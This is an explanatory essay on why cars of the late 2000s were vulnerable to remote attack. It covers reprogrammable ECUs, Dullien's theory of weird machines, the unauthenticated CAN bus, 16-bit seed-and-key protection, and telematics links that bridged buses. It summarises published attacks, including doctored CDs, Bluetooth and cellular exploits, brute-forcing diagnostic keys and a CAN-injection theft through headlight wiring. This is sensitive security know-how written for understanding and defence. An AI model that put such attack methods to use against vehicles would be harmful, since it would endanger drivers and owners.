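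A chip whose program is permanently fixed at the factory is nearly as hard to change as a mechanical part, because an intruder must replace the chip. Some car owners did replace chips to get more engine power. *State of the Art* (Wolf, Weimerskirch and Wollinger, 2007), a survey of car security, lists this "chip tuning" among the manipulations that carmakers wanted to prevent.

The next step was the reprogrammable microcontroller, a small processor with rewritable memory on the same chip. It lets a carmaker correct a software mistake without replacing the ECU, and Wolf and colleagues expected more ECUs to become reprogrammable. It also lets an intruder change the program without opening the unit. If the ECU accepts the new program, the intruder can do anything with its motors and valves that the ECU can. The new program remains after the driver switches off the engine, and the hardware looks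 unchanged.

This kind of attack still takes a lot of work, because the program has to suit the particular chip. Checkoway and colleagues found several processor families in their car. They had to modify their disassembler, a tool that turns a chip's code into readable instructions, and write support for the tyre-pressure unit from scratch.

A full operating system on a processor makes an intruder's work easier. It runs many programs at once, stores files, handles network connections and lets a carmaker use software written by others. The telematics unit in the 2009 car had a Unix-like operating system, from the same broad family as those that ran many internet servers. This gave intruders familiar tools and a place to put their own programs.

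The Bluetooth attack shows how much this helped. The flaw left room for only a small piece of code, which might have been a serious obstacle on a bare microcontroller. On the telematics unit, the code only had to start a Unix shell, a program that accepts typed commands, which then downloaded a larger program over the car's 3G connection. The workshop adapter ran Linux, came with standard programs for remote login and file transfer, and had a poorly chosen administrator password. Checkoway and colleagues found ECUs somewhat harder to work with than desktop computers, but manageable with effort.

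Car computers later became more like PCs. *0 Days And Mitigations Roadways To Exploit And Secure Connected BMW Cars* (Cai, 2019) describes a BMW dashboard unit that ran the QNX operating system on an Intel x86 chip, the type of processor in most PCs.

Carmakers did not move every ECU through these steps together. A throttle ECU does not need files or a web connection, so a microcontroller is enough, but it can receive messages over a network that also includes a telematics unit.

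### How a song can act as a program

The researchers made a CD player send messages to other ECUs by giving it a song. A music file is only supposed to supply sounds, so a program that reads one seems very different from a program that accepts new firmware. Security researchers have developed a theory of why such attacks are possible.

In 2017, Thomas Dullien, who had long experience of writing such attacks, gave the theory a precise form in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. In his account, a programmer starts by imagining a machine that has certain states and moves between them in response to inputs. A music player, for instance, might be stopped, paused or playing at a certain point in a song. The programmer then writes a program that makes a general-purpose computer imitate this intended machine, rather than building it out of metal.

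The computer can be in far more states than the machine its designers intended. Some correspond to the intended machine's states, and others are harmless steps between them. Dullien calls the rest "weird states". They have no meaning in the design, and a programming mistake, a hardware fault or damage to the stored program can put the processor into one.

The processor then keeps running the same code, but on values the programmer never expected. Each further input changes those values, so someone who understands the changes can choose a series of inputs that produces the result they want. The inputs serve as instructions, and Dullien calls the resulting accidental computer a weird machine. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that breaks a security property of the intended machine.

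The doctored song followed this pattern. The player mishandled an undocumented feature of the music format, so the song's data ran past the memory set aside for it and into adjacent memory. That memory held values that the player checked continually and the addresses of routines that it would later run. Arbitrary data there only crashed the player, so the researchers worked out which values would pass the checks and which addresses would lead to code of their choosing.

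Dullien's own example is a simpler system, a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs, each with a password and a secret. When someone submits a stored password, the server returns the matching secret and deletes the pair. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so an attacker who makes n guesses should have at most an n/2^32 chance of learning somebody else's secret.

He wrote two versions of this server. One keeps the pairs in a plain table and searches it from the beginning. The other is faster because each record stores the address of the next. He then imagined an attacker who can pause the server once and flip a single bit of its memory, except in the few cells that represent the processor's registers.

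Against the linked version, the attack goes as follows.

1. The attacker stores and removes several pairs so that one of their own records ends up directly before the victim's.
2. They flip a bit in a stored address, which makes it point one cell too far along. The server now reads the attacker's secret as a password, the following address as a secret, and the victim's password as the address of the next record.
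3. The attacker submits their own secret as a password. The server finds a match and deletes what it takes to be a record. In doing so, it overwrites the victim's password with the address of the next free space, which in the example is 12.
4. The attacker submits 12 as a password and receives the victim's secret.

The server ran only its own code, carrying out its normal operations for finding and deleting records, but with one wrong address. Dullien proved that, in the version with the plain table, flipping a bit helps the attacker no more than about 10,000 extra interactions with the server would. That is a very small advantage, because there are more than four billion possible passwords.

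Both versions would pass a test of whether the server returns the right secrets. A buyer who ran only such tests would have no reason to avoid the vulnerable version, and might prefer it because it is faster. Carmakers buying a CD player or a telematics unit from a supplier could have had the same problem.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of this to blame on programmers. An introduction in Communications of the ACM described a shift from seeing exploitability as the result of a programmer's error to seeing it as a built-in property of the target. Dullien thinks that human error is probably the most common way into a weird state, but that complexity then helps the attacker. This seems right for the music player. An attack of this kind needed the unchecked length, but the same mistake in a much simpler program might have been useless to an attacker. Dullien's table version also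 shows that complexity does not make every program exploitable, and that a careful designer can sometimes prove a limit on what an attacker can do.

Car engineers could hardly have read this work while designing the 2009 car. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a conference talk, a shortened version of which was given at the Chaos Communication Congress in Germany in late 2010. Dullien wrote that people who built exploits had known the basic ideas for much longer but rarely published them in a form outsiders could use. The Dartmouth paper also treats a working exploit as the proof that the target contains a weird machine. By that standard, nobody had published such a proof for a whole car before the experiments of 2010 and 2011.

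### Warnings from personal computers and medical devices

Even without the theory, carmakers could have looked at other products that had gone through the same change, most obviously the personal computer. In the early 1990s, most home PCs had no permanent connection to a network, and viruses spread largely on floppy disks. When people connected their PCs to the internet, strangers anywhere could exploit software mistakes that had mattered little on an isolated machine. In 1999 the Melissa virus spread around the world in e-mailed Word documents, which many users thought of as text, not as programs.

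The basic technique was older than that. Trail of Bits' *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird* (2018) dates the contest between attackers and defenders of software to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the internet in 1988. The worm spread partly by sending a Unix service more text than the service had room for. The researchers used much the same technique in 2011 when they called the car's telematics unit, which also ran a Unix-like system.

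Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled medical radiation machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six people, according to Leveson in *Medical Devices*. Its makers had relied on software for protection that hardware interlocks had provided in an earlier model. No attacker was involved, but the accidents showed the danger of replacing a physical safeguard with software. Thirty years later, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that many people still believed that software, unlike hardware, does not fail.

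An attack on an implantable defibrillator came much closer to the car experiments. In 2008 Daniel Halperin and colleagues studied a model that had gone on sale in the US in 2003 and that doctors adjust by radio. They worked out part of its radio protocol and used their own transmitter to read patient data, change the device's settings and make it deliver a shock that could have endangered a patient. They did this on a bench, at a range of several centimetres. The device accepted commands without checking who had sent them, so the attack did not need a weird machine. Tadayoshi Kohno, a co-author, later worked on the 2010 and 2011 car papers.

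The pattern was arguably visible by 2000, when anyone who followed computing knew that software written for an isolated machine could become dangerous once strangers could send it data. A carmaker that put a Unix-like operating system and a phone connection into a car was adopting technology with a public record of attacks. In 2007, Wolf and colleagues cited the internet as evidence that attempts to add security afterwards normally fail. The defibrillator then showed that small devices without a PC's operating system were also at risk.

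But the comparison had weaknesses. Wolf and colleagues themselves listed ways in which the computers in cars differed from PCs. Most had small processors and little communication with the outside world, attackers often had physical access to them, and the computers' low price left little money for elaborate protection. The variety of chips also made attacks more laborious than on PCs, where one program could run on millions of nearly identical machines. A PC virus usually destroyed data or wasted time, so an engineer responsible for a throttle might reasonably have thought of it as a different problem.

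Microsoft had made PC software for more than 25 years before Bill Gates told his staff, in January 2002, to put security ahead of new features. It would be harsh to expect engineers who designed throttles in the 1990s to have understood the problem sooner than the largest software company did. Halperin and colleagues published their paper in May 2008, when carmakers had largely finished designing their 2009 models, so it could not have changed much in those cars.

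These excuses are much stronger for the throttle than for the telematics unit. The throttle ECU had a small processor and no outside connection, which fits the list of differences. The telematics unit had an operating system, a permanent phone link and code that processed messages from outside, and engineers were designing such units after a decade of well-publicised attacks on PCs. It was similar enough to a PC that its designers should have expected hostile input. To expect an attack on the throttle too, an engineer had to realise that a message from the telematics unit could reach the throttle and that the throttle would act on it.

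## Why the control network and the diagnostic port trusted every sender

An ECU can act on a false message from the telematics unit because CAN messages don't identify their sender. Bosch's engineers left the sender out deliberately, which made the network cheaper and easier to extend. American law required carmakers to give independent mechanics access to the diagnostic port, and carmakers protected it mainly against owners who might tamper with their own engines.

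### What Bosch wanted from CAN

The project began with a plan to put three ECUs into one car, for the engine, the automatic gearbox and the anti-lock brakes. Connecting them would, for example, let the engine reduce its torque during each gear change (Kiencke and Kytölä, 1996, *CAN, a Ten Years' Anniversarial Review*). Bosch rejected both separate wires and a single central computer. The computer would have needed an expensive processor, and its failure would have affected all three functions.

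Networks for factory machines already existed, but carmakers would only accept hardware that cost about a tenth as much. *Application Specific Microcontroller for Multiplex Wiring* (Kiencke and Dais, 1987) described a version of CAN that could be added to a cheap microcontroller without making the chip much bigger. *In-Vehicle Networking* (Phail and Arnett, 1986) listed similar aims for an in-car network, including low cost, little extra work for the processor, consistent data and short transmission times.

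A car is also electrically noisy, and interference can change a 0 on the wire into a 1. *Automotive Serial Controller Area Network* (Kiencke, Dais and Litschel, 1986), the paper that introduced CAN, promised error handling that would keep the network safe in these conditions. Bosch's *CAN Specification Version 2.0* (1991) advertises "a very high level of security", but the protections it describes are all against errors and broken units. The German word *Sicherheit* means both safety and security, which may explain the wording.

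### A message, field by field

A CAN message travels in a frame, which has the following parts in its standard format.

| Field | Bits | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of frame | 1 | Lets all units synchronise |
| Identifier | 11 | Names the content, such as engine speed, and sets the priority |
| Request bit | 1 | Distinguishes data from a request for data |
| Control | 6 | Gives the number of data bytes, with two bits in reserve |
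| Data | 0 to 64 | Carries up to eight bytes |
| Checksum | 15, plus 1 fixed bit | Lets receivers detect corruption |
| Acknowledgement | 2 | Lets any receiver confirm that the frame arrived intact |
| End of frame | 7 | Marks the end |

A frame with eight data bytes has 108 bits and is followed by a three-bit pause. After any five identical bits in a row, the sender inserts a bit of the opposite value, which can add as many as 24 bits to the frame. At 500 kilobits per second, the frame and its pause take between 0.22 and 0.27 milliseconds.

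If two units start sending at the same moment, the identifier determines which one continues. A 0 on the wire is "dominant" and a 1 is "recessive", so if one unit sends a 0 while another sends a 1, the wire carries a 0. Each unit compares the wire with the bit it has just sent and stops immediately if it sent a 1 but reads a 0.

Suppose that the brake ECU wants to send message 291 and the air conditioning wants to send message 304 (the numbers are invented).

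| Bit of the identifier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brakes (291) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Air conditioning (304) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | stops | | | |
| Wire | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first six bits are the same, so neither unit detects the other. At the seventh bit, the air conditioning sends a 1, reads a 0 and stops sending. The brake message continues undamaged, and the air conditioning resends its message when the bus is free. The lower number always wins, so if there are no errors, the most urgent message waits only for the current frame to finish, which takes at most about a quarter of a millisecond.

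This scheme gives brakes priority over air conditioning without a central controller. But the priority belongs to the identifier, and any unit can send any identifier. Carmakers normally assign each identifier to one ECU during design, though nothing on the bus enforces the assignment. An attacker who controls the CD player can send message 291, and the receivers will treat it as coming from the brakes. An attacker who sends identifier 0 continuously will always win priority and keep the other units from sending anything.

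### Why leaving out the sender was an advantage

Bosch listed the benefits of working without addresses. An engineer can add a unit without changing the hardware or software of any existing unit. Each receiver decides from the identifier whether a message concerns it, so any number of units can use the same message. CAN also ensures that either all units accept a message or none do, so the gearbox and the speedometer, for instance, work with the same version of a reading.

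These properties suited the way carmakers sell cars. A buyer may order a model with or without parking sensors, an automatic gearbox or a better radio. If every message had to name its recipients, the engineers would have to reprogram the brake ECU whenever somebody ordered a radio that adjusts its volume to the car's speed. With CAN, the radio listens for the speed message.

A sender address alone would not have stopped an attacker, because whoever controlled the CD player could have put the brake ECU's address in the message, just as anyone can write a false return address on an envelope. Receivers would also have needed proof that the address was genuine, and CAN has no field for that either.

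### A checksum stops noise but not an attacker

To calculate the checksum, the sender treats the bits of the frame as one long binary number. It divides this number by a fixed one, using a simplified division without carrying, and sends the remainder with the frame. The receiver repeats the calculation.

A 3-bit checksum makes the method easier to follow. Suppose the data is 1101 and the divisor is 1011. The sender adds three zeros to the data, divides, gets the remainder 001 and sends 1101 001. If noise changes the third bit, the receiver gets 1111 001. It calculates the remainder for 1111, gets 111 instead of 001, and rejects the message. An attacker who wants the receiver to accept 1111 does the same division and sends 1111 111, which passes.

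CAN's 15-bit checksum has 32,768 possible values, so a message with random corruption will match its checksum by chance about once in 32,768 times. In practice, corruption usually affects only a few bits, and CAN always detects up to five scattered errors in a message, any odd number of errors, and any burst shorter than 15 bits. It also has other checks, such as having the sender monitor the wire while it transmits. With all the checks together, Bosch puts the chance that a corrupted message goes unnoticed at less than 4.7 in 100 billion.

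If a bus carries 2,000 messages a second and the owner drives for an hour a day, the bus carries about 2.6 billion messages a year. If noise damaged one in a thousand, which would be a bad case, about 2.6 million would be damaged. If the car missed one in 32,768 of those, about 80 false messages would get through every year. At Bosch's combined rate, one would get through about every 8,000 years.

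These checks don't stop an attacker's message, which is undamaged and has a correct checksum. The attacker doesn't need to know the formula, because the chip that connects an ECU to the bus automatically calculates the checksum for every message it sends.

One of the error-handling rules can help an attacker. Each unit adds 8 to a counter when one of its transmissions fails and subtracts 1 when one succeeds. At 256, it disconnects itself from the bus. This is a sensible way to stop a broken unit from disrupting the others, but it also lets an attacker disconnect a healthy unit by spoiling 32 of its transmissions in a row.

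### What a proof of identity would have cost

The standard solution is a message authentication code, a kind of checksum that depends on a secret key. Receivers use the key to check the code, so an attacker who lacks the key has to guess the code. The US government published a standard for such codes in 1985, a year before Bosch presented CAN. Bosch's engineers could therefore have known about them, but the codes were hard to fit into a CAN frame.

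A full-length code from AES, a widely used cipher, has 16 bytes, but the whole data field holds only eight. A carmaker would have to shorten the code, which would make it easier to guess. The last column below assumes that an attacker fills a 500-kilobit bus with guesses, about 4,500 a second, and that the receiver never locks them out.

| Length of the code | Data bytes left | Average time to guess one |
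| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 bits | 7 | 0.06 seconds |
| 24 bits | 5 | 1 hour |
| 32 bits | 4 | 11 days |
| 64 bits | 0 | 130 million years |

The frame also needs a counter, because otherwise an attacker could record a genuine brake command with its code and send it again later. A 24-bit code and an 8-bit counter together take up half of the eight-byte data field. Engineers who needed all eight bytes for data would have to split the message across two frames, roughly doubling its traffic.

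Processor speed was another constraint. The Freescale S12XD, a 16-bit car chip from the 2000s, takes about 0.66 milliseconds to run AES once, and the bus can deliver almost three full frames in that time. The chip couldn't check every frame on a busy bus, but an ECU uses only some of the messages. Checking one message that arrives every 10 milliseconds would take under 7 percent of the processor's time, and checking ten such messages would take two-thirds. The Infineon TC1797, a much faster chip for engines, runs AES in about 0.06 milliseconds. So by the late 2000s authentication was practical for a few important messages, at least on the better processors.

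Managing the keys is also difficult. If all 40 ECUs in the family car share one key, an attacker who extracts it from the CD player can send messages that appear to come from the brakes. If each pair of ECUs has its own key, the car needs up to 780 keys, and a message with three receivers needs three codes. Dividing 24 bits among them leaves only 8 bits per code, which an attacker can guess in a fraction of a second. Somebody must also load new keys whenever a mechanic replaces an ECU, which is awkward for an independent workshop if only the carmaker can do it.

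In 1986, a car's bus had no outside connection, so authentication would have been a poor use of money. By the time carmakers added telematics units, the network's design was well established, and every supplier built parts for it. Carmakers could still have authenticated only the brake commands, or used a gateway to block those from the telematics unit.

### The diagnostic port and the Clean Air Act

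In 1990 the US Congress added section 202(m) to the Clean Air Act. The section, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, requires a standard connector on all vehicles for diagnosing the emissions equipment. Access through the connector must be unrestricted and "shall not require any access code" or any device that only the manufacturer sells. The data must also be usable without special decoding information.

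Congress had a good reason for this. According to EPA's *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (1995), a fifth of vehicles produced 60 percent of tailpipe hydrocarbons because their emissions equipment had seriously malfunctioned or deteriorated. Independent mechanics did up to 80 percent of all repairs and worked on more of the older cars, which polluted most, but some manufacturers did not give them all the information they needed. Carmakers also depended on these mechanics. Many admitted, in comments described in EPA's *Control of Air Pollution From Motor Vehicles and New Motor Vehicle Engines* (2003), that their dealers had too few service bays for all the cars on the road.

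The law bans access codes only for the emissions diagnostic system. It did not require carmakers to leave other systems, such as the brakes, open to attack, or prevent them from protecting the firmware. In its 1995 rule, EPA explicitly allowed "encryption or other measures" for reprogramming and gave manufacturers until December 1997 to introduce them. The agency did not require any, on the grounds that manufacturers could best judge the risks of tampering and of losing trade secrets.

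The same rule records a dispute about test commands, which let a diagnostic tool temporarily take control of a part from its ECU. A mechanic might use one to raise the idle speed and see whether the motor responds. The carmakers objected to sharing these commands with other toolmakers because a mechanic who used them wrongly could damage the car. They said most of the safeguards were in their own diagnostic tools, not in the cars. General Motors expected that it would have to redesign its systems if it released the information.

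Many cars of the early 1990s relied on the diagnostic tool to send only sensible commands. An attacker with a different tool would have faced no such limit. The manufacturers promised to build safeguards into the computers of all new vehicles by 1999, and EPA required them to share the commands from 1997, with exceptions for older models. So the rules on access gave carmakers a reason to make the ECUs rely less on the tool. But the discussion was still about careless mechanics and badly made tools. When General Motors raised deliberate misuse, it was worried about companies that sell unauthorised engine settings for more power.

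The 2003 rule also required carmakers, from model year 2004, to support SAE International's *J2534* (2002), a standard for reprogramming cars from an ordinary PC. It was meant to make any carmaker's software work with any toolmaker's adapter. The workshop adapter that Checkoway and colleagues attacked was a J2534 adapter. By model year 2008, all new cars had to use CAN at 500 kilobits per second for emissions diagnostics, where some had used other protocols. Carmakers even had to provide the information a mechanic needs to restart the anti-theft system after replacing an ECU.

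These requirements made it cheaper to get the equipment for an attack. But dealers' tools had never been secret enough to offer much protection, and a carmaker could follow the 2003 rule and still secure its firmware. It could add a cryptographic signature to each new version, which the ECU could check before accepting the file. An independent mechanic could then install genuine firmware as easily as a dealer could, but neither could install a forged version.

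### A 16-bit key

Most carmakers used a simpler protection called seed and key, which resembles the identity check on the telematics unit's phone calls. The ECU sends a challenge, called the seed, and the diagnostic tool sends back a reply, called the key. A correct key unlocks the ECU's protected functions.

SAE International's *E/E Data Link Security* (1991) responded to California's rules against tampering with emissions equipment. It warns that improper changes to an ECU's memory could damage electronics, put the car in breach of the law, or harm the manufacturer's security interests. A later standard on the same subject, ISO 15031-7 (ISO, 2001), gave fuel and ignition settings, anti-theft systems and the odometer as examples of what to protect. The standards were therefore probably meant to keep out owners who wanted more power, sellers who wanted the odometer to show a lower mileage,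 and thieves. All of them would normally have had physical access to the car, and only the thieves would have been acting against the owner.

In the 2009 car that Koscher and his colleagues examined, the keys had 16 bits, so there were 65,536 possibilities. An ECU accepted one attempt every 10 seconds. Trying every key would take about 7.6 days, and on average an attacker would find the right one in half that time. Each ECU's seed was fixed, so the same key would continue to work. An attacker could also try several ECUs at once.

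A week of guessing is an obstacle for someone who has borrowed a car for an afternoon, but hardly one for a program that already runs on the telematics unit and can keep guessing whenever the car is on. With a 32-bit key and the same delay, the search could have taken up to 1,361 years. The longer key would have added two bytes to a message that an ECU rarely receives, so the extra traffic from authentication does not explain the choice of a 16-bit key. Sixteen bits were probably enough to stop the intruders the designers had in mind.

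Some of the car's ECUs did not enforce even this. The carmaker had a standard that specified which functions should require a key and which commands an ECU should refuse as unsafe. Koscher and his colleagues found several departures from it in their 2010 paper:

- The telematics unit used the same seed and key as all similar units, and its software ignored the result of the check. The researchers could replace its firmware without any key.
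- The body ECU revealed its own reprogramming key to anyone who asked for that part of its memory. The standard prohibited this.
- The engine ECU should have refused to enter reprogramming mode with the engine running. It entered this mode while the researchers were driving on a closed course, and the engine stopped.
- ECUs obeyed a command to stop communicating while the car was moving, although the standard told them to refuse when this was unsafe.
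- Some dangerous test commands worked without the key that was supposed to protect them.

This evidence comes from one model, so other carmakers may have followed their standards better. But somebody at this company had considered dangerous commands carefully enough to write rules about them, and the finished ECUs did not follow those rules. To find the problem in the telematics unit, a tester would have had to try a wrong key and check that the unit refused it.

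### What has changed since

Seed and key is still in use. *Unlocking the Potential of Seed-Key Exchange Guide* (Gardiner and Ohr, 2024) describes it as the protection for most diagnostic functions in trucks. Carmakers can make it strong with long keys and unpredictable seeds, but not all of them do. *From ECU to VSOC* (2025), a paper on monitoring diagnostic attacks, cites a flaw published in 2024 in which the blind-spot sensor of the Nissan Altima generated predictable seeds. This weakness is similar to the repeating challenges of the 2009 telematics unit.

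Even a strong key protects only the functions that require it. *The Vehicle May Be Sick* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers used diagnostic messages to restart ECUs, or to disable steering and throttle control while the vehicle was moving. In another experiment, the attacker waited until a genuine tool had unlocked an ECU, then blocked the tool's messages and sent different ones. The ECU accepted them because it had checked the tool only once, at the start. Mobility Engineering's *Sharpening the Focus on OBD-II Security* reports that SAE International, at NHTSA's urging, set up a working group on ways to harden the port. The group had to deal with the old conflict between keeping the car secure and giving many parties the data they want from it.

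Newer versions of the CAN bus have largely removed the shortage of space. General Motors and Bosch began work on a faster version, CAN FD, in 2011, because carmakers were spending too long loading software into new cars at the factory. A CAN FD frame carries up to 64 bytes of data, so a full 16-byte authentication code, which is twice as large as the data in an original CAN frame, takes up a quarter of the space. CAN XL, which became part of the international standard in 2024, carries up to 2,048 bytes, and the same code takes up less than 1 percent. CAN in Automation says its members are specifying a security protocol for CAN XL. AUTOSAR, a software standard that many carmakers share, has supported cryptography on the older buses since 2015, and some newer cars authenticate selected messages. Even with larger frames, a carmaker still has to distribute the keys and decide which messages need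 a code.

Thieves have exploited buses without such codes. In 2023 Ken Tindell, a CAN specialist, described a method he had worked out with Ian Tabor, a security researcher whose Toyota RAV4 had disappeared from outside his house the year before. The thief pulls away the trim around a headlight, connects a small device to the wires behind it and sends a false message that the car has recognised its key. A gateway forwards this to the engine's bus, and the engine ECU releases the immobiliser. Another false message unlocks the doors. The thief doesn't have to break the encryption between the key and the car, because the part that checks the key reports the result to the other ECUs in an ordinary CAN message. Cars often stay on the road for fifteen years or more, so many with this weakness will still be in use long after carmakers have fixed it in new models.

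## How entertainment and phone links came to be joined to the brakes and engine

A network that doesn't check who sent a message is fairly safe if outsiders can't reach any unit on it. By 2009 the units on a car's network included a radio that read discs and a telematics unit that answered phone calls. The radio and the brakes had become connected through separate features, most of them useful and some meant to save lives. No feature of that period needed the radio to operate the brakes, and nobody has reported a carmaker deciding that it should be able to.

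### Features that each needed one connection

A radio that plays louder at higher speed can use the wheel speed that the brake ECU already measures, as the speedometer does, instead of having its own sensor. Connecting the radio to the bus takes a few wires and a few lines of code.

Cars used to have a separate buzzer for an open door or an unfastened seat belt. Carmakers could save a part by having the radio play the chime through its speakers whenever another ECU sent a request. In many General Motors cars of the 2000s, owners who replaced the factory radio lost the chimes unless they bought an adapter. Checkoway and colleagues list chimes, hands-free functions and messages on the console among the reasons media systems are on the CAN bus.

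Door locks need even more connections. In many cars the doors lock when the car drives off, which requires data on its speed or gear position. After a crash, a signal from the airbag controller unlocks them so that rescuers can get in. They also respond to the key fob and, in a car with telematics, to an operator in a call centre. The unit that works the locks therefore exchanges data with both safety and convenience equipment, and there is a good reason for each connection.

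Carmakers also connected units so that mechanics could update them all from the OBD-II port, without taking the dashboard apart. According to Checkoway and colleagues, some media systems were on the bus only so that they could be maintained through the same port. Several 2011 models had Wi-Fi receivers that, as far as the researchers knew, carmakers used mainly to program the cars on the assembly line. Ford offered Wi-Fi in the 2012 Focus so that passengers could get online.

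A radio connected to a car's data bus also receives signals from outside the car. Checkoway and colleagues tested this link with the Radio Data System, which broadcasts short texts such as the station's name alongside FM music. They reprogrammed the CD player, which was part of the same unit as the radio, to send a set of CAN messages whenever a particular station name arrived. They used a weak transmitter, but a 5-watt one can send these texts reliably up to about 10 kilometres.

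They did something similar with the tyre-pressure sensors. The ECU that receives the sensors' radio signals broadcasts the pressures over the CAN bus, where any other unit can read them. The researchers programmed the telematics unit to wait for a reading that would not normally occur, and they then sent that reading from a transmitter beside the car. In both experiments the attacker had already taken over a unit by another route, so the station name and the tyre pressure served only as triggers. But a designer who made tyre pressures available to the dashboard would hardly have thought of them as a way to send commands to a telematics unit.

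### A worked example with six units

A hypothetical car has six units. Its engineers assign the engine, the brakes and the airbag controller to a fast bus, and the door locks, the radio and the telematics unit to a slow one, but at first they connect none of them. The carmaker then adds features one at a time, connecting only the two units that each feature needs. If those units belong to different buses, the engineers connect one of them to both buses.

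The 2009 test car is the basis for assuming that a unit can send messages to any other unit on its bus, and that an attacker can reprogram a unit on both buses to pass messages between them.

| Step | New feature | Units linked | What an attacker in the radio can reach | Pairs with a path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Engine power drops when the wheels spin | Brakes, engine | Nothing | 1 |
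| 2 | Seat belts tighten before a predicted crash | Brakes, airbag controller | Nothing | 3 |
| 3 | A chime sounds when a door is open | Door locks, radio | Door locks | 4 |
| 4 | An operator can unlock the doors | Telematics unit, door locks | Door locks, telematics unit | 6 |
| 5 | The car calls for help after a crash | Airbag controller, telematics unit | Everything, including the brakes | 15 |
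| 6 | The radio's volume follows the speed | Brakes, radio | Everything | 15 |
| 7 | The doors unlock after a crash | Airbag controller, door locks | Everything | 15 |

The radio is first linked to the brakes at step 5, when the engineers connect the telematics unit to the fast bus so that it can receive crash signals. That feature involves neither the radio nor the brakes, so the people responsible for them might not hear about the change. A reviewer who asked whether the airbag controller and the telematics unit should communicate would correctly say yes.

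The last column shows why the change is so abrupt. Before step 5 there are two separate groups of three units. Joining them creates paths between 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of units, one from each group, although the carmaker wanted only one of those paths. Cancelling the emergency call would not have kept the groups apart for long, because the volume feature at step 6 or the door feature at step 7 would also have joined them.

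A car with 30 units has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs of units. If half the units are on each bus, a single unit that joins the buses creates 225 new paths. Seventy units form 2,415 pairs, and an engineer who spent one working day on each pair would need about ten years. Very likely no team reviewed them all, especially since different suppliers had designed many of the units.

However, engineers could have found the problem without reviewing every pair, by listing the units connected to more than one bus and checking what each could pass on. Checkoway and colleagues wrote that cars have only a small number of such ECUs, and the car that Koscher and colleagues examined in 2010 had two. So the number of pairs explains why the path could appear without anyone noticing, but it explains less well why nobody found it later.

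### Most of the features only needed to listen

The example treats every link as two-way because an ordinary CAN chip can send as well as receive. The features often need much less than a two-way link.

| Feature | What has to be sent | Must the slow bus send to the fast bus? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume follows speed | Speed, to the radio | No |
| Doors unlock after a crash | Crash signal, to the door locks | No |
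| Emergency call | Crash signal, to the telematics unit | No |
| Warning chimes | Request for a sound, to the radio | No |
| Remote unlocking | Command from the telematics unit to the door locks | No |
| Remote diagnosis | Question to the engine ECU, and its answer | Yes |
| Slowing a stolen car | Command from the telematics unit to the engine ECU | Yes |
| One route for all updates | New firmware, to any ECU | Yes, if the update arrives on the slow bus |

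A carmaker could have provided the first five through a gateway that passed the speed and the crash signal to the slow bus and sent nothing back. The radio in the six-unit car would then have adjusted its volume without being able to send messages to the brakes. The carmaker would have had to add a unit or program an existing one more carefully, and somebody would have had to update the list of permitted messages for each new feature.

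A gateway helps less with the last three. If the telematics unit must be able to slow the car, the gateway has to let the command to slow down through, and an attacker who controls the unit can send it too. The carmaker then has to protect the telematics unit or have the engine ECU check that the command came from the call centre.

Checkoway and colleagues thought that the features people wanted required too many connections for the critical units to be put on a physically isolated network. They suggested instead that a unit on several buses should accept new firmware only from the bus with the smallest attack surface. In the example, a mechanic could still reprogram the telematics unit from the fast bus, but an attacker who had taken over the radio could not. They acknowledged that this would make such attacks harder but would not stop them all.

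### Why the buses were separate in the first place

Checkoway and colleagues learned from people in the industry that carmakers often built two buses, even though the two would be joined, for bandwidth and ease of integration rather than for security.

Simple arithmetic shows why bandwidth was a concern. Suppose that the engine, gearbox and brakes together send 30 full-length messages every 10 milliseconds. In the worst case, these take up 81 percent of a 500-kilobit bus. If the doors, seats and climate control add 800 messages a second, the total reaches 103 percent, and some of the least urgent messages never get through. Those 800 messages would take up 86 percent of a separate 125-kilobit bus, which is tight but possible.

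Integration probably means making units from different suppliers work together. With two buses, a carmaker can test the doors and seats without a working engine network and use the same body electronics in models with different engines. The wiring for the slow bus is also less demanding.

These are good reasons for two buses, but they hardly restrict what may cross between them. An engineer who wants to save bandwidth will ask how many messages the connecting unit forwards, but an attacker does not need many. A false brake command repeated 100 times a second would use less than 3 percent of the fast bus's capacity. An engineer designing for security would have had to ask which messages could do harm, even if only one could.

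There were exceptions, and the test car was partly one. Koscher and his colleagues reported in 2010 that the carmaker's standard allowed gateways to be reprogrammed only from the fast bus, presumably to keep an attacker on the slow bus from taking one over. The researchers recommended much the same rule a year later. But the carmaker's rule did not cover the telematics unit, one of the two units that joined the buses. That unit did not formally count as a gateway because its job was to make calls, not to pass messages between buses.

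### OnStar's services, 1996 to 2010

General Motors' OnStar is an example of how a telematics unit came to need so many connections. When it launched in 1996, an operator could speak to the driver, receive an automatic call after an airbag inflated, locate a stolen car and unlock the doors. The unit needed a signal from the airbag system and a way to work the locks, but it did not need to send anything to the engine or brakes.

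Around 2000, General Motors began fitting OnStar at the factory in many of its models. From the 2004 model year, some cars could also report how severe a crash had been, which helps an ambulance service decide whom to send. In the mid-2000s OnStar started to e-mail owners a regular report on the condition of the engine, airbags and anti-lock brakes. The telematics unit had to get data from ECUs on both sides of the car's network to produce this report.

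In October 2007, General Motors announced Stolen Vehicle Slowdown for a range of 2009 models. It was meant to prevent dangerous police chases. After the owner has reported a theft and the police have the car in sight, an operator sends a signal that gradually reduces engine power, while the steering and brakes continue to work. OnStar used it in October 2009 to stop a Chevrolet Tahoe that a carjacker had taken in Visalia, California. That year OnStar also added a command that prevents a stolen car from restarting, and in 2010 it introduced phone apps that let owners lock, unlock and start some models.

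Over about fourteen years, the telematics unit went from receiving crash signals to reducing the power of a moving car. The slowdown feature had sensible safeguards, but a program running on the unit could bypass most of them, because those were steps for people to follow. The owner had to report the theft, the police had to confirm that they could see the car, and the operator had to decide to act.

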